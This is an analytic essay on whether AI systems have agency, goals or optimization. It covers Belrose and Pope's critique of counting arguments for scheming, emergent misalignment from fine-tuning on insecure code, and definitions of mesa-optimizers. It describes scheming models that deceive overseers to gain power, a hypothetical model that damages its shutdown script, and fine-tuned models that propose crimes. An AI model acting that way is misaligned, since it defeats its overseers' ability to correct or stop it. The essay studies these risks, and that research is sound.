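A plausible explanation resembles the one for "sound". For people and animals, different frames usually give the same answer. A dog's skin separates it from its surroundings, its movements originate inside that boundary, and the same dog learns from what happens next. People can therefore call the dog an agent without noticing that they have chosen a frame. In software, these features can belong to different things. One process may train a model, another may run its commands, and a hundred copies may act at once without learning from one another's mistakes. People still use the word "agent" as they do for dogs, so they still expect one answer.

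If that is right, people should answer easily about animals and hesitate when the choices conflict. A little evidence comes from the discussion of *We are confused about agency*, a LessWrong essay about a common saying in AI safety research. One commenter listed about twenty candidates and asked which were agents. The respondent said yes to a nematode worm, a dog and a human, called a thermostat "a very weak agent, or not an agent", and said the idea was only sometimes useful for the United Kingdom. But the same person also said yes without hesitation to an ant swarm and to Amazon, so this one person's answers only partly fit the prediction.

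Another commenter argued more broadly that people get confused because they look for separate agents in the world when all separation comes from how we model it. Somebody replied that this would prove too much, since the bonds within a chair are far stronger than any between the chair and the floor, and far more information flows within each commenter's brain than between commenters through their comments. The first commenter answered that even saying this requires a model. That is true, but it applies to chairs as much as to agents, and a chair can still be physically separated from the floor.

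The reply suggests a way to choose among boundaries. The engineers could measure how much information their copies exchange. If the copies rarely communicate, it makes sense to treat each one as a separate system. If they all read from and write to the same memory, the case for treating them as one system is stronger.

### The account in new cases

Most of the cases that Abel and colleagues discuss have an obvious second frame. The third test requires cases that don't. Suppose a stone rolls down a hill by chance and blocks a pipe. On the definition in *Discovering Agents*, the stone alone is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. Including its origin in the frame makes no difference, because nobody chose the stone or put it there. At the other extreme, Kenton and colleagues say that their method reliably classifies humans as agents, because people usually change what they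 do when they learn that its consequences have changed. So in some cases the reasonable frames seem to give the same answer.

Abel and colleagues could reply that preferring this definition is already a choice of frame. Someone with a looser idea of goals might say that the stone has the goal of blocking the pipe. But if changing what a word means always counts as changing the frame, then whether something is a chair also depends on the frame, and the claim isn't specific to agency. The claim is more interesting if it means that people who agree on a definition can still reach opposite verdicts because they drew the boundary or picked the variables differently. That version is true of the thermostat but apparently false of the stone.

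A language model with fixed weights, the numbers it learned in training, is a better test for the engineers' purposes. Smolin and Wilder told such models how serious each kind of mistake would be, and the most capable ones largely decided accordingly. The policy adapts to its consequences if "policy" means what a model does about a particular patient, but it is fixed, like the thermostat's, if "policy" means the whole rule that takes a prompt and produces an answer. Two people can therefore accept the same definition of an agent and disagree about this model, as the account implies. Nobody wrote that verdict down before the experiment, so it is only modest support, but it suggests that the account holds for systems that people have to monitor.

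### Many-sided, or missing a concept?

If the best frame depends only on the purpose, the engineers should expect to keep choosing frames case by case. But if researchers lack some central idea about agents, finding it might give the engineers a general rule. *We are confused about agency* includes contributors who disagree about which is more likely.

According to the essay, people in the research tradition around MIRI often say that "we are confused about agency" as a reason to delay advanced AI until the mathematics is better. The author thinks there is about a 65 per cent chance that "confused" is the wrong description. Agency may instead be like life. All organisms are subject to evolution and thermodynamics, and most or all carry genetic information in DNA, but they survive by many different mechanisms. Similarly, economics, statistics, decision theory and computer science already share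 powerful concepts for describing agents. The remaining problems are narrower, such as how to build a system that reliably lets people correct it.

The author's best argument for tackling those problems directly comes from programming. Nobody has a method for verifying arbitrary programs, but people can write particular programs to be verifiable. Designers might likewise build one AI system that behaves predictably without a theory of every possible agent.

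Critics replied that biologists before Darwin could have made the same case for biology. Those biologists also had an extensive literature and, after Linnaeus, a scheme for classifying species, but they did not yet understand evolution or genetics. Another reply compared agency with space and time before Einstein. Physicists then had accurate equations for both and could have told anyone who felt confused to work on specific problems. On this view, the known faults in expected utility theory are clues to a better theory.

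The author doubts that agency resembles physics in this respect, and sees no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. One critic argued that any such theory should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits go away. The author agreed, but pointed out that this only constrains what such a theory would look like if one existed. People also remember the historical examples because of how they turned out, as they do Pauli's dismissal.

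The critics have a better argument about systems that modify themselves. Designers might attach a safeguard to a part that the system later replaces. To choose a part that will last, they would need to know what a mind keeps as it changes itself, and that looks like a general question about agents. Verifying the program doesn't solve this problem unless the proof also covers whatever the program turns itself into.

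The two sides are closer than they first appear, since both think researchers don't yet have the concepts they need to align AI, meaning to make its behaviour fit what people intend. The author objects to calling this confusion about agency in general, while one critic thinks the missing concepts are central to what an agent is. The author thinks it would be a mistake to study agents in general in the hope of learning, for example, what makes a system trustworthy. This view would look much stronger if someone, without using any general theory of agents, built a system that let people correct it and showed that it would still do so after rewriting itself.

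## Whether a system has a goal: testing the claim that there is only behaviour

Two engineers can agree on what they mean by "the model" and still disagree about whether it wants to keep running. A goal reductionist would say they can only disagree about what the model does, because talk of wants and goals just classifies patterns of behaviour. Belrose and Pope (2024) defended this view in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* as part of an argument that AI systems are unlikely to scheme. A schemer, in their sense, plans to escape and gain power while deceiving people into thinking it shares their interests.

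### Counting goals

The argument they attack comes from *Scheming AIs*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A model that does well in training because it wants what its trainers want must have a fairly specific goal, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since doing well in training would help it keep that goal and act on it later. So there are "more" possible schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

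Belrose and Pope answer with the case of a neural network that researchers trained on 992 problems in adding two numbers below 10,000. There are 100 million such problems, and nearly all the functions that get the 992 right get most of the others wrong. Such networks do learn to add, though by the same reasoning they should memorize their examples and fail on everything else. Training doesn't choose at random among the functions that fit the examples, so counting those functions is a poor guide to which one training will produce.

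Someone might reply that it makes sense to count goals, even if it makes no sense to count functions, because goals explain behaviour. Belrose and Pope think this assumes a "goal slot", a part of the model that holds its goal, with separate machinery for achieving whatever is in the slot. They call the view behind it goal realism. In their own view, a trained model has learned many habits that different situations trigger, and people may or may not find it convenient to sum these up as a goal. They expect goal slots to be rare because a network that could serve any goal has to give up the shortcuts that suit the task it was built for. They also invent a hospital planning program to show that even an objective stored inside a system may not describe what the system does.

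They also use an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, which are the only small black dots in its pond. Fodor pointed out that natural selection can't favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at black dots, because both kinds catch the same flies. He took this to be a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, reply that Fodor was wrong to assume there is one precise thing the frog aims at. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave suitably in the situations they are likely to meet, and developers only have to do the same with AI systems.

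Belrose and Pope conclude from this that an AI's goals are easy to predict. Training makes a model imitate the behaviour in its data. If people would describe that behaviour as pursuing a certain goal, they can usefully describe the model as pursuing a similar one. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

### Clean and messy goals

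Some readers in the essay's discussion wanted to repair the counting argument by giving more weight to simple goals. The repaired version correctly predicts that networks learn to add rather than memorize, because adding is simpler. Its defenders say it also predicts trouble, because many simple goals are unintended. A critic reasonably asked what the counting still contributes once simplicity determines the weights. Nobody in the discussion settled which goals are simple for a neural network.

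Carlsmith does not assume a goal slot and distinguishes two kinds of goal-directedness. In the clean kind, a system's goal is separate from its means of pursuing goals. The messy kind comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires. He thinks people are somewhere in between. They can work out how to do a task they have never done before, but they also grab a cookie because they walked past the jar. He expects AI systems of roughly human ability to be partly messy too, because rules of thumb are quick and often work better than explicit reasoning on familiar tasks.

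Carlsmith concedes much of what Belrose and Pope say about how models work, but he doesn't think it removes the danger. People are messy, and some of them seek power. A model made of habits could also seek power if its habits worked together well enough in new situations.

Messiness does make scheming less likely in one respect. Carlsmith imagines two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the job so he can give his wages to animal charities, while Fred simply enjoys the work. Bob will probably do the job worse, even if he is just as able and tries just as hard, because his compassion gets in the way. If a model's values and abilities are similarly mixed, a schemer might do worse in training than a model that cares about the task, and training would tend to remove it. A schemer's good behaviour must also depend on a calculation that behaving well will serve its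 goals later, so it can't consist entirely of fixed habits. Deciding what "goal" means can't tell us whether a particular model makes such calculations, because that depends on how the model works.

Reductionism doesn't have to be about behaviour either. Somebody could reduce goals to states of the network, much as a chemist reduces heat to the motion of molecules. Belrose and Pope admit this in a footnote, but they think behaviour is more basic because a system's goal can't change without changing what the system would do in some possible situation. They point out that a change that made no difference in any situation would have no practical consequences.

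### Which pattern wins in an unfamiliar situation

That footnote uses "behaviour" in a broad sense, which covers what a system would do in every possible situation. The claim that training data makes goals easy to predict uses a narrower sense, which covers only the behaviour in the data. Before a biologist rolls black beads past the frog, "flies or dots?" is a good way to ask what it will do. The frog's ancestors never encountered beads, so their behaviour doesn't show the answer. Once she knows whether the frog snaps at beads, at white flies and at anything that smells of flies, she has no reason to ask what it really aims at.

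The discussion of the essay includes a real case of this kind. Researchers trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to go right, and did not go after the coin when they put it elsewhere. During training, "go right" and "get the coin" had required the same moves. The researchers fixed this by moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes. A participant cited the fix as evidence that counting arguments are too pessimistic, since the program could have learned any number of stranger rules from the new episodes and didn't. That seems right, but one could not tell from the original data which of the two obvious rules the program would follow.

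Belrose and Pope acknowledge the difficulty and list several "major open questions", including which of the contradictory patterns in the training data become more influential in unfamiliar situations, and how these patterns affect what a model does when it works as an agent for a long period. They consider this a strength, because researchers can study patterns of behaviour but can only speculate about a hidden actress with alien motives.

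Both items on the engineers' list concern a shutdown, the sort of unfamiliar situation that Belrose and Pope leave open, and the engineers' model works as an agent. So the account restates the engineers' question more clearly, and an answer would be as useful to the company as before.

The account does dissolve a narrower question. If two descriptions of a system's goal imply the same behaviour in every situation, including after any change to the system, it is pointless to ask which one is the true goal.

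Belrose and Pope also try to explain why people expect more than this. They call goal realism a trick of language. Once someone labels part of a program an "objective", they argue, readers imagine that the program wants something. The students who saw a bully in a cardboard triangle suggest that people do this readily. But people also ask about goals because the answers help them predict one another. Someone who learns that a colleague wants to move to Lisbon can guess how she will respond to an advertisement neither of them has seen. A reductionist has to explain why this works so well for people before saying it won't work for models.

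### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Even a complete record of what a system would do in every situation would not reveal a goal without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this about programs meant to infer what people want from their behaviour. The paper describes a person by a reward function, which assigns numbers to actions in each situation, and a planner, which turns the rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases.

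Suppose a hotel guest always takes juice on hot days and tea on cold days. Here are three explanations:

| Planner | Reward for juice when hot | Reward for tea when hot | Reward for juice when cold | Reward for tea when cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the drink with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-rational: takes the drink with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Fixed rule: juice if hot, tea if cold, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

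All three explanations predict every choice correctly, so watching the guest for another year won't help us choose between them. Preferring the simplest explanation won't separate the first two either, because they are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given explanation, and a programmer can turn the first explanation into the second just by replacing "highest" with "lowest" and putting a minus sign in front of the rewards.

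The fixed rule does at least as well. Take any explanation of the guest's behaviour, however elaborate. Running it produces the behaviour, and a few more instructions turn the behaviour into a fixed rule with no rewards. If those extra instructions have length c, then

K(fixed rule, no reward) ≤ K(any explanation that fits) + c

The fixed rule is therefore always within c of the simplest explanation. A believable account of a real person is probably much longer, because it has to include the ways that person goes wrong. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the believable account is much longer, and they call this a conjecture. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone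 could invent one in which the believable account is a single symbol.

The choice of explanation matters to anyone who has to act on it. Suppose a robot stocks the guest's fridge. If the first explanation is right, it should buy juice for hot days. If the second is right, the guest has been making a mistake every day, and the robot should buy tea for hot days instead. If the third is right, it can buy anything. If we assume nothing about the planner, then whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits the record makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

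People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. One might be that adults usually know how to get a drink they like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and it isn't clear that we can safely apply them to an AI system.

A reductionist can welcome the result, because it shows that behaviour doesn't pick out a single goal. But it also counts against the claim that goals are easy to predict from behaviour. If the engineers' model damages the shutdown script in every test, it might be following its instructions clumsily or resisting skilfully. Engineers who are about to install a more capable version need to know which, because greater skill would make the clumsy model safer and the resisting one more dangerous. Even with a record of what the present version does in every situation, they can't predict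 what the next version will do without adding an assumption or looking inside the model.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts

Instead of asking which goal a system really has, we can ask how much a proposed goal helps to predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* turns Dennett's intentional stance into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It works as follows:

1. Propose a goal, as a utility function over outcomes.
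2. For each level of success at that goal, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This gives a range of predictions, from a hopeless pursuer of the goal to a perfect one, that assume nothing else about the system.
3. Choose the prediction that best fits what the system actually does.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probabilities that it gives to the system's actions, and subtract the figure for guessing at random.

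Suppose a robot faces four doors, one of which leads to its charger. It takes that door 85 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time. The proposed goal is to reach the charger, and the other doors are equally useless for this, so the best prediction matches the robot's behaviour exactly. Its score is

0.85 × ln(0.85/0.25) + 0.15 × ln(0.05/0.25) ≈ 1.04 − 0.24 = 0.80

Scores are in nats, units of information based on the natural logarithm. A robot that always took the right door would score ln 4, about 1.39, and one that chose at random would score 0.

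Now suppose the proposed goal values the doors at 3, 2, 1 and 0. If a robot with this goal sometimes missed the best door, we would expect it to take the second-best more often than the worst. This robot doesn't, so the same behaviour scores only about 0.69. The score separates goals that a casual observer might treat as equivalent.

The measure does not distinguish a goal from its opposite. With the values 3, 2, 1 and 0, a robot that always took the worst door would score 1.39, the same as one that always took the best. MacDermott and colleagues, who devised the measure, note that they could give such a robot a negative score by multiplying by −1 whenever a system does worse than chance. But the robot would go through the same door either way, so the sign would be a convention about what to call its goal.

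They tried the measure on a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge and a target square in a corner. As they made a program's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the target area, even programs that performed perfectly scored lower, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The score stayed high when they let an algorithm search for the best-fitting goal. The programs always headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal of reaching just those squares predicted their behaviour better than the goal they had been given.

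A goal reductionist should like this measure, since it treats a goal as a summary justified by how well it predicts behaviour. Smolin and Wilder treated beliefs similarly. But the measure has limits that matter to the engineers. If the proposed goal can concern the system's own actions, every system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues don't think scoring a language model on the text it produces would be informative. The score also covers only the situations in which someone has tested the system. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation, as Kenton and colleagues did with the mouse, might distinguish a true goal from one that happened to fit, but they leave this to later work.

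### Looking for goals in a thousand networks

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score describes how well an observer's model fits a system, not a property of the system.

Some of their objections concern borderline cases. In a grid with no cheese, a mouse that is looking for cheese may behave just like one that is wandering about. If the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, its moves again don't show whether it has a goal. So a low score can mean that there is too little evidence to tell, as well as that the mouse has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues say the same about their measure, so these cases are a reason to interpret the score carefully and to test the mouse somewhere else.

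The objection about detail is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese or any cheese? Would it go for cheese it couldn't eat until tomorrow, or for cream cheese? Each question adds a condition to the goal, and there is always another to add. An engineer can stop once the remaining conditions make no difference to her decision, but then her purpose sets the level of detail, which is roughly what Rajcic and Søgaard claim. They also point out that two mice competing for the same cheese each have to guess what the other will do, and that the calculations soon become too large to carry out.

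Looking inside the system may not avoid these difficulties. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the points lay in different places. They then gave each network's raw weights to a second program, a probe, to identify which task the network had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't encode goals directly, because so many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

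Reading the raw weights is an unfair test. In a network with a hidden layer, one can reorder the hidden units, along with their connections, without changing any output. Ten units have 3,628,800 orders, so networks that do exactly the same thing can look quite different to a program that reads their weights as a list. The weights still determine everything the network does. One could find out which task it had learned by showing it points from each task and checking which ones it sorted correctly, unless the same solution happened to work for both. So the experiment shows that this way of reading the weights failed, but not that there was nothing to find.

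These networks also don't pursue anything. They sort points, and their "goal" is only the task somebody trained them on. It would be better to look for a goal in a system that takes many steps towards an outcome, and to look in its activations, the numbers a network computes while it handles a particular input.

### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked there. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published, find its way through square grids with walls. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time.

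They first studied the model's behaviour. It made more wrong moves on larger grids and in denser mazes, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the target every time. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games. If so, a pattern from training sometimes overrode the instruction in the prompt, which is a small example of what Belrose and Pope leave open.

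Arghal and colleagues next trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The better of two kinds of probe identified roughly 70 per cent of the squares. It reproduced the walls imprecisely but placed the model and the target, on average, within two squares of their true positions. They treated this reconstruction as the model's own map and checked whether the model's moves made sense on it. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, about 58 per cent were right on the reconstructed one.

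This matters to the dispute about goals because a model that takes a wrong turn may have been heading for the target with a poor map, or may not have been heading for the target at all. It may be hard to tell which from the moves alone. The figure of 58 per cent supports the first explanation for many of the errors, but it would be more convincing alongside a comparison with randomly distorted grids. There are only four possible moves, so a move that is wrong on the real grid might often be right on a randomly distorted one. The model's moves also matched the real grid better overall than they matched the reconstruction.

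The probes also recovered some of the model's plans. Just before the model gave its answer, one probe could predict its next move 66 per cent of the time. Before the model started to reason, another could predict its next five moves in exact order 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing.

Arghal and colleagues have not shown that the map causes the moves. They replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a grid where the target or the model was in a different place. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions where they had read the map, had no effect. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in all the layers at once, either where the model reads the grid or immediately before it answers. Goal realism requires goals to be inner causes, so information that a researcher can read from the model but can't use to redirect it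 is only suggestive evidence. The target also came from the prompt, so the experiment is evidence about how a model pursues a goal it has been given, and gives engineers no more or less reason to worry about unwanted goals.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result that makes a good new test case for goal reductionism, because Belrose and Pope had already published their account. They paired 6,000 requests for help with Python programming with answers that each contained a security flaw. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on these pairs. It wrote insecure code, as one would expect, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment.

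*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts their controls. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, and models fine-tuned on the same insecure code mostly did not either when the request explained that it was for a security course. The change therefore depended on something about giving flawed code to a person who hadn't asked for it, not on the flawed code alone.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and found it in many other settings. Training on bad advice about health, law, money or car maintenance also caused it. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly. The effect appeared in a version of the model that had never had safety training. It also appeared when they used reinforcement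 learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers, although a reward contains far less information than 6,000 written examples. Training on people's own writing produced it much less reliably. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured it in four models with published weights. They fine-tuned each on 5,400 subtly harmful answers in one of three subjects. They then asked it eight open-ended questions thirty times each and had another model grade the answers. These are the percentages that were coherent and misaligned:

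| Model | Bad medical advice | Bad legal advice | Bad security advice | Good advice (highest of the three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9 | 23.8 | 27.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7 | 21.3 | 26.7 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5 | 16.7 | 18.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 0 |

The questions invite this kind of answer, so the figures don't measure how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. The comparison with good advice still shows that the content of the training mattered.

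A reader of Belrose and Pope in 2024 could have predicted that a model trained on insecure code would write more of it, but their account gave no reason to expect malice on other subjects. A reductionist can now reply that the model had already learned to link sabotage with other malice before fine-tuning, from a vast amount of text, much of it about villains. People who secretly sabotage a customer's program tend to be villains in other ways too, so on this view fine-tuning on sabotage made the model behave more like them.

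Several experiments support this reply. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features. They found a feature they call the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in the original training text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more direct test, which identified a small set of directions in the model's activity before any fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning prevented the broad misbehaviour, and adding them to the original model produced it.

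Other results complicate the reply. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated such features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents reliably made a model misaligned only after a language model had turned their content into questions and answers. So the villains may be in the original text, but which texts bring them out depends on form as well as content. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models that had learned from different mixtures of text, one of which included extra material about well-behaved AI systems. All four became misaligned after the same kinds of fine-tuning. Changing what a model learns from text about AI was therefore not enough to prevent misalignment, though the reply could still be right, because villains also appear in plenty of text that has nothing to do with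 AI.

The reply is also incomplete. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona account does not predict how coherent the new character will be or whether that character explains everything the model does. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuned models played a range of roles more crudely, and proposes that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart.

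This case is therefore consistent with Belrose and Pope's account but is only weak evidence for it. The account always covered everything a model had learned from, so appealing to the original text does not add a new exception, as Delta kept doing. But nobody used the account to predict which patterns in that text would take over. If the malice had not appeared, a reductionist could have said that the helpful patterns were stronger.

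The experiments also pose a problem for the view that researchers should study only behaviour. Wang and colleagues could sometimes tell from the toxic persona feature that a training procedure was causing misalignment before their tests of the model's answers showed it. This inner state exists before the bad behaviour, can help predict it and produces it when strengthened, so it is close to what goal realists call a goal.

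These features may still not be goals, because they seem to work more like a character or a tone of voice than like an outcome the model steers towards. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened three different features in Gemma 2, one made it declare that the world should worship it, another made it lecture about the proper roles of men and women, and the third made it call for mass mobilization. None of this shows the model choosing different means to reach the same end when circumstances change. Both sides could agree that models have inner dispositions that researchers can find and alter, and leave open whether any of these work as goals.

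*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarizes the most worrying follow-up for the engineers, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. The researchers produced emergent misalignment under realistic conditions, then applied the usual safety training. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so good behaviour in a chat is weak evidence about the shutdown script. The misalignment did not appear when the researchers used additional documents to break the model's association between cheating on its training tasks and being bad in general.

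Given that result, reductionists could make their view more credible by making predictions before the next fine-tuning run. They could write down which patterns they expect to spread to which situations, including agentic tasks such as a simulated shutdown, and then run the tests. If they were right more often than people who look inside the model, the engineers would have a good reason to stop asking what it wants. Until then, the engineers should keep the script where the model can't access it.

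## Whether a system is optimizing: testing definitions by result, by convergence and by internal search

Engineers who give up asking what a model wants may ask instead whether it is optimizing. "Optimization" is one of the words Soares admitted he could not explain without great care, though the new question sounds more technical. Researchers have defined it by the result a system achieves, by whether the system keeps returning to that result, and by what goes on inside the system. Whether a tree counts as optimizing depends on which definition is used.

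### Three definitions

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky defines optimization by its result. One ranks every possible outcome and counts how many are at least as good as the one that occurred. Then

optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Optimization power is measured in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of someone who achieves the second-best outcome out of eight. Two outcomes are at least that good, so the power is −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. An outcome in the top 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits, and each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. The player who sorts five cards into ascending order achieves one arrangement out of 120, which scores about 6.9 bits. If some outcomes are more likely than others, the formula replaces this share with the probability of getting an outcome at least as good without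 any optimization.

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization by convergence. An optimizing system tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, called its basin of attraction, even when disturbed along the way. Flint's example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting a guess to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, it returns to 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. The basin is somewhat smaller than Flint claims, because the program doesn't recover from every number. If someone overwrites the guess with −3, the program settles on −1.414, whose square is also 2.

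*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by internal search, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Whether a system does this depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its behaviour. Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense because it searches for network weights that score well. Hubinger and colleagues worried that it might produce a network that is itself an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer, with an objective that no programmer chose.

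### A bottle cap, a ball, a tree and a chess program

The AI researcher Daniel Filan used a bottle cap to challenge definitions by result. It seems absurd to call a cap an optimizer, but by such a definition it can score higher than a chess program. Suppose a bottle held 100 molecules of water, and without a cap each would be equally likely to end up inside or outside. All of them staying inside would be one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely arrangements, so a cap that kept them there would score 100 bits of optimization. A chess program that picks the best of three legal moves scores only about 1.6 bits for that move.

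Yudkowsky's essay answers this by requiring that talk of optimization shorten the description of what happens, and that there be no better description without it. There is no need to say that a coin wants to come up heads if one can say that it always does. Similarly, one can describe the cap as a rigid lid without mentioning optimization. Yudkowsky stated this condition a decade before Filan's example, so it isn't monster-barring.

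The condition still causes trouble because it depends on what the observer knows. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict people as if they were machinery and would not need to treat them as optimizers. By the same reasoning, a chess program stops being an optimizer for anyone who can calculate its every move. One commenter inferred that playing checkers takes no optimization, now that a program can play it perfectly. Another replied that producing the solution may still have taken optimization. The engineers can calculate any of their model's outputs by running it, but that doesn't make its plans less dangerous.

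Flint's definition excludes the cap without an extra condition. The target states are those with all the water inside. If a molecule gets out, nothing draws it back, so the basin is no larger than the target. But Flint wrote the definition knowing about the cap, so this is only weak evidence for the definition.

A ball in a valley does qualify as an optimizing system, because it rolls to the bottom from any point in the valley, even if someone nudges it on the way. Flint accepts this and treats optimization as a matter of degree. A barrier would stop the ball, whereas a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over. Adding the robot also makes the system more fragile, because a tiny change to the robot's code might disable it or make it carry the ball to the top.

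Flint's favourite example is a tree, which grows towards its full size after losing leaves or branches and can sprout a new trunk if someone cuts it down. No closed system can keep this up forever, because its source of energy runs out, so Flint suggests allowing an outside power supply or setting a time limit. Hubinger and colleagues hold that a tree is not an optimizer, because plants only carry out rules of thumb that evolution selected.

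A chess program that compares moves by their scores clearly searches internally, but one that looked up the same moves in a huge stored table would not. Whether the program meets the convergence definition is less clear, because the system has to include the opponent. That system converges on a win for the program only if the program usually wins however the opponent plays. When two equally strong programs play each other, the game doesn't tend towards a win for either, although both are searching hard.

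| Case | By result | By convergence | By internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Yes; no, with the condition about better descriptions | No | No |
| Ball in a valley | Yes; no, with the same condition | Yes, weakly | No |
| Growing tree | Yes | Yes, with a power supply or time limit | No |
| Chess program | Yes, but the condition excludes it for anyone who can calculate its moves | Yes, against weaker opponents | Yes, if it compares moves |

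Filan later devised a case that causes the opposite problem. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, someone is playing Go well and thinking hard about how to win. The Go master Shin Jinseo stands unnoticed behind the player and will take over if the player makes bad moves or dies. If a system counts as optimizing only when it makes an outcome likelier than it would be without the system, the player is not optimizing to win, because Shin would be more likely to win.

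Yudkowsky's measure has a related difficulty, because someone must choose a baseline for what would have happened without optimization. If the baseline is Shin playing and winning 99 per cent of the time, a win counts as only −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.01 bits, but the same win counts as far more if the baseline is random moves.

Filan thinks Flint's definition correctly counts the player as optimizing to win. This is better evidence than the bottle cap, because Flint's definition came first. But that definition applies to whole systems. With Shin in the room, the player's side tends to win even if the player isn't trying, so convergence alone doesn't show what the player is doing.

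### Dissolving the optimizer

Filan also asked whether a person's liver is optimizing that person's bank balance, since nobody can earn money without one. A liver can't be described as briefly as a lid, so Yudkowsky's condition doesn't obviously exclude it. Flint answers that the person and the economy together are an optimizing system, and that there is generally no answer to which part is doing the optimizing. Asking this is as mistaken as asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. Flint advises readers to "dissolve the concept of an optimizer" and ask about the whole system.

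This works well for the liver, because anyone who knows what a liver does and what happens without one has nothing left to predict. Flint also explains why people ask. They believe they have a centralized mind with centralized intentions, so they look for something similar in other systems. That is a plausible start, but it doesn't describe the steps by which the confusion arises.

The engineers may have a better reason to ask which part of their system is optimizing, because they may want to know which part to change. Flint's essay preserves this question in two of its measures. "Duality" is how far what does the optimizing can be separated from what it acts on. "Retargetability" is whether a microscopic change would give the system a different target. When a robot moves a vase, the robot does the optimizing, and changing a few memory cells could send the vase elsewhere. A tree has no such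 separate part, and changing the shape of its leaves would require altering the DNA in all its cells. So whether the engineers' question has an answer depends on how their system works.

They would also like to know what it will do somewhere new. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, much like the video game with the coin, a program learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. Even if it reaches the door from every starting point, and so counts as an optimizing system, that doesn't show whether it would go to a blue door or to some other red object in a new maze.

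Someone who says optimization is only convergence hasn't answered this. They could say that the basin of attraction already includes mazes with blue doors, but nobody can describe that part of the basin before running the program in those mazes. Goal reductionists face the same difficulty with behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

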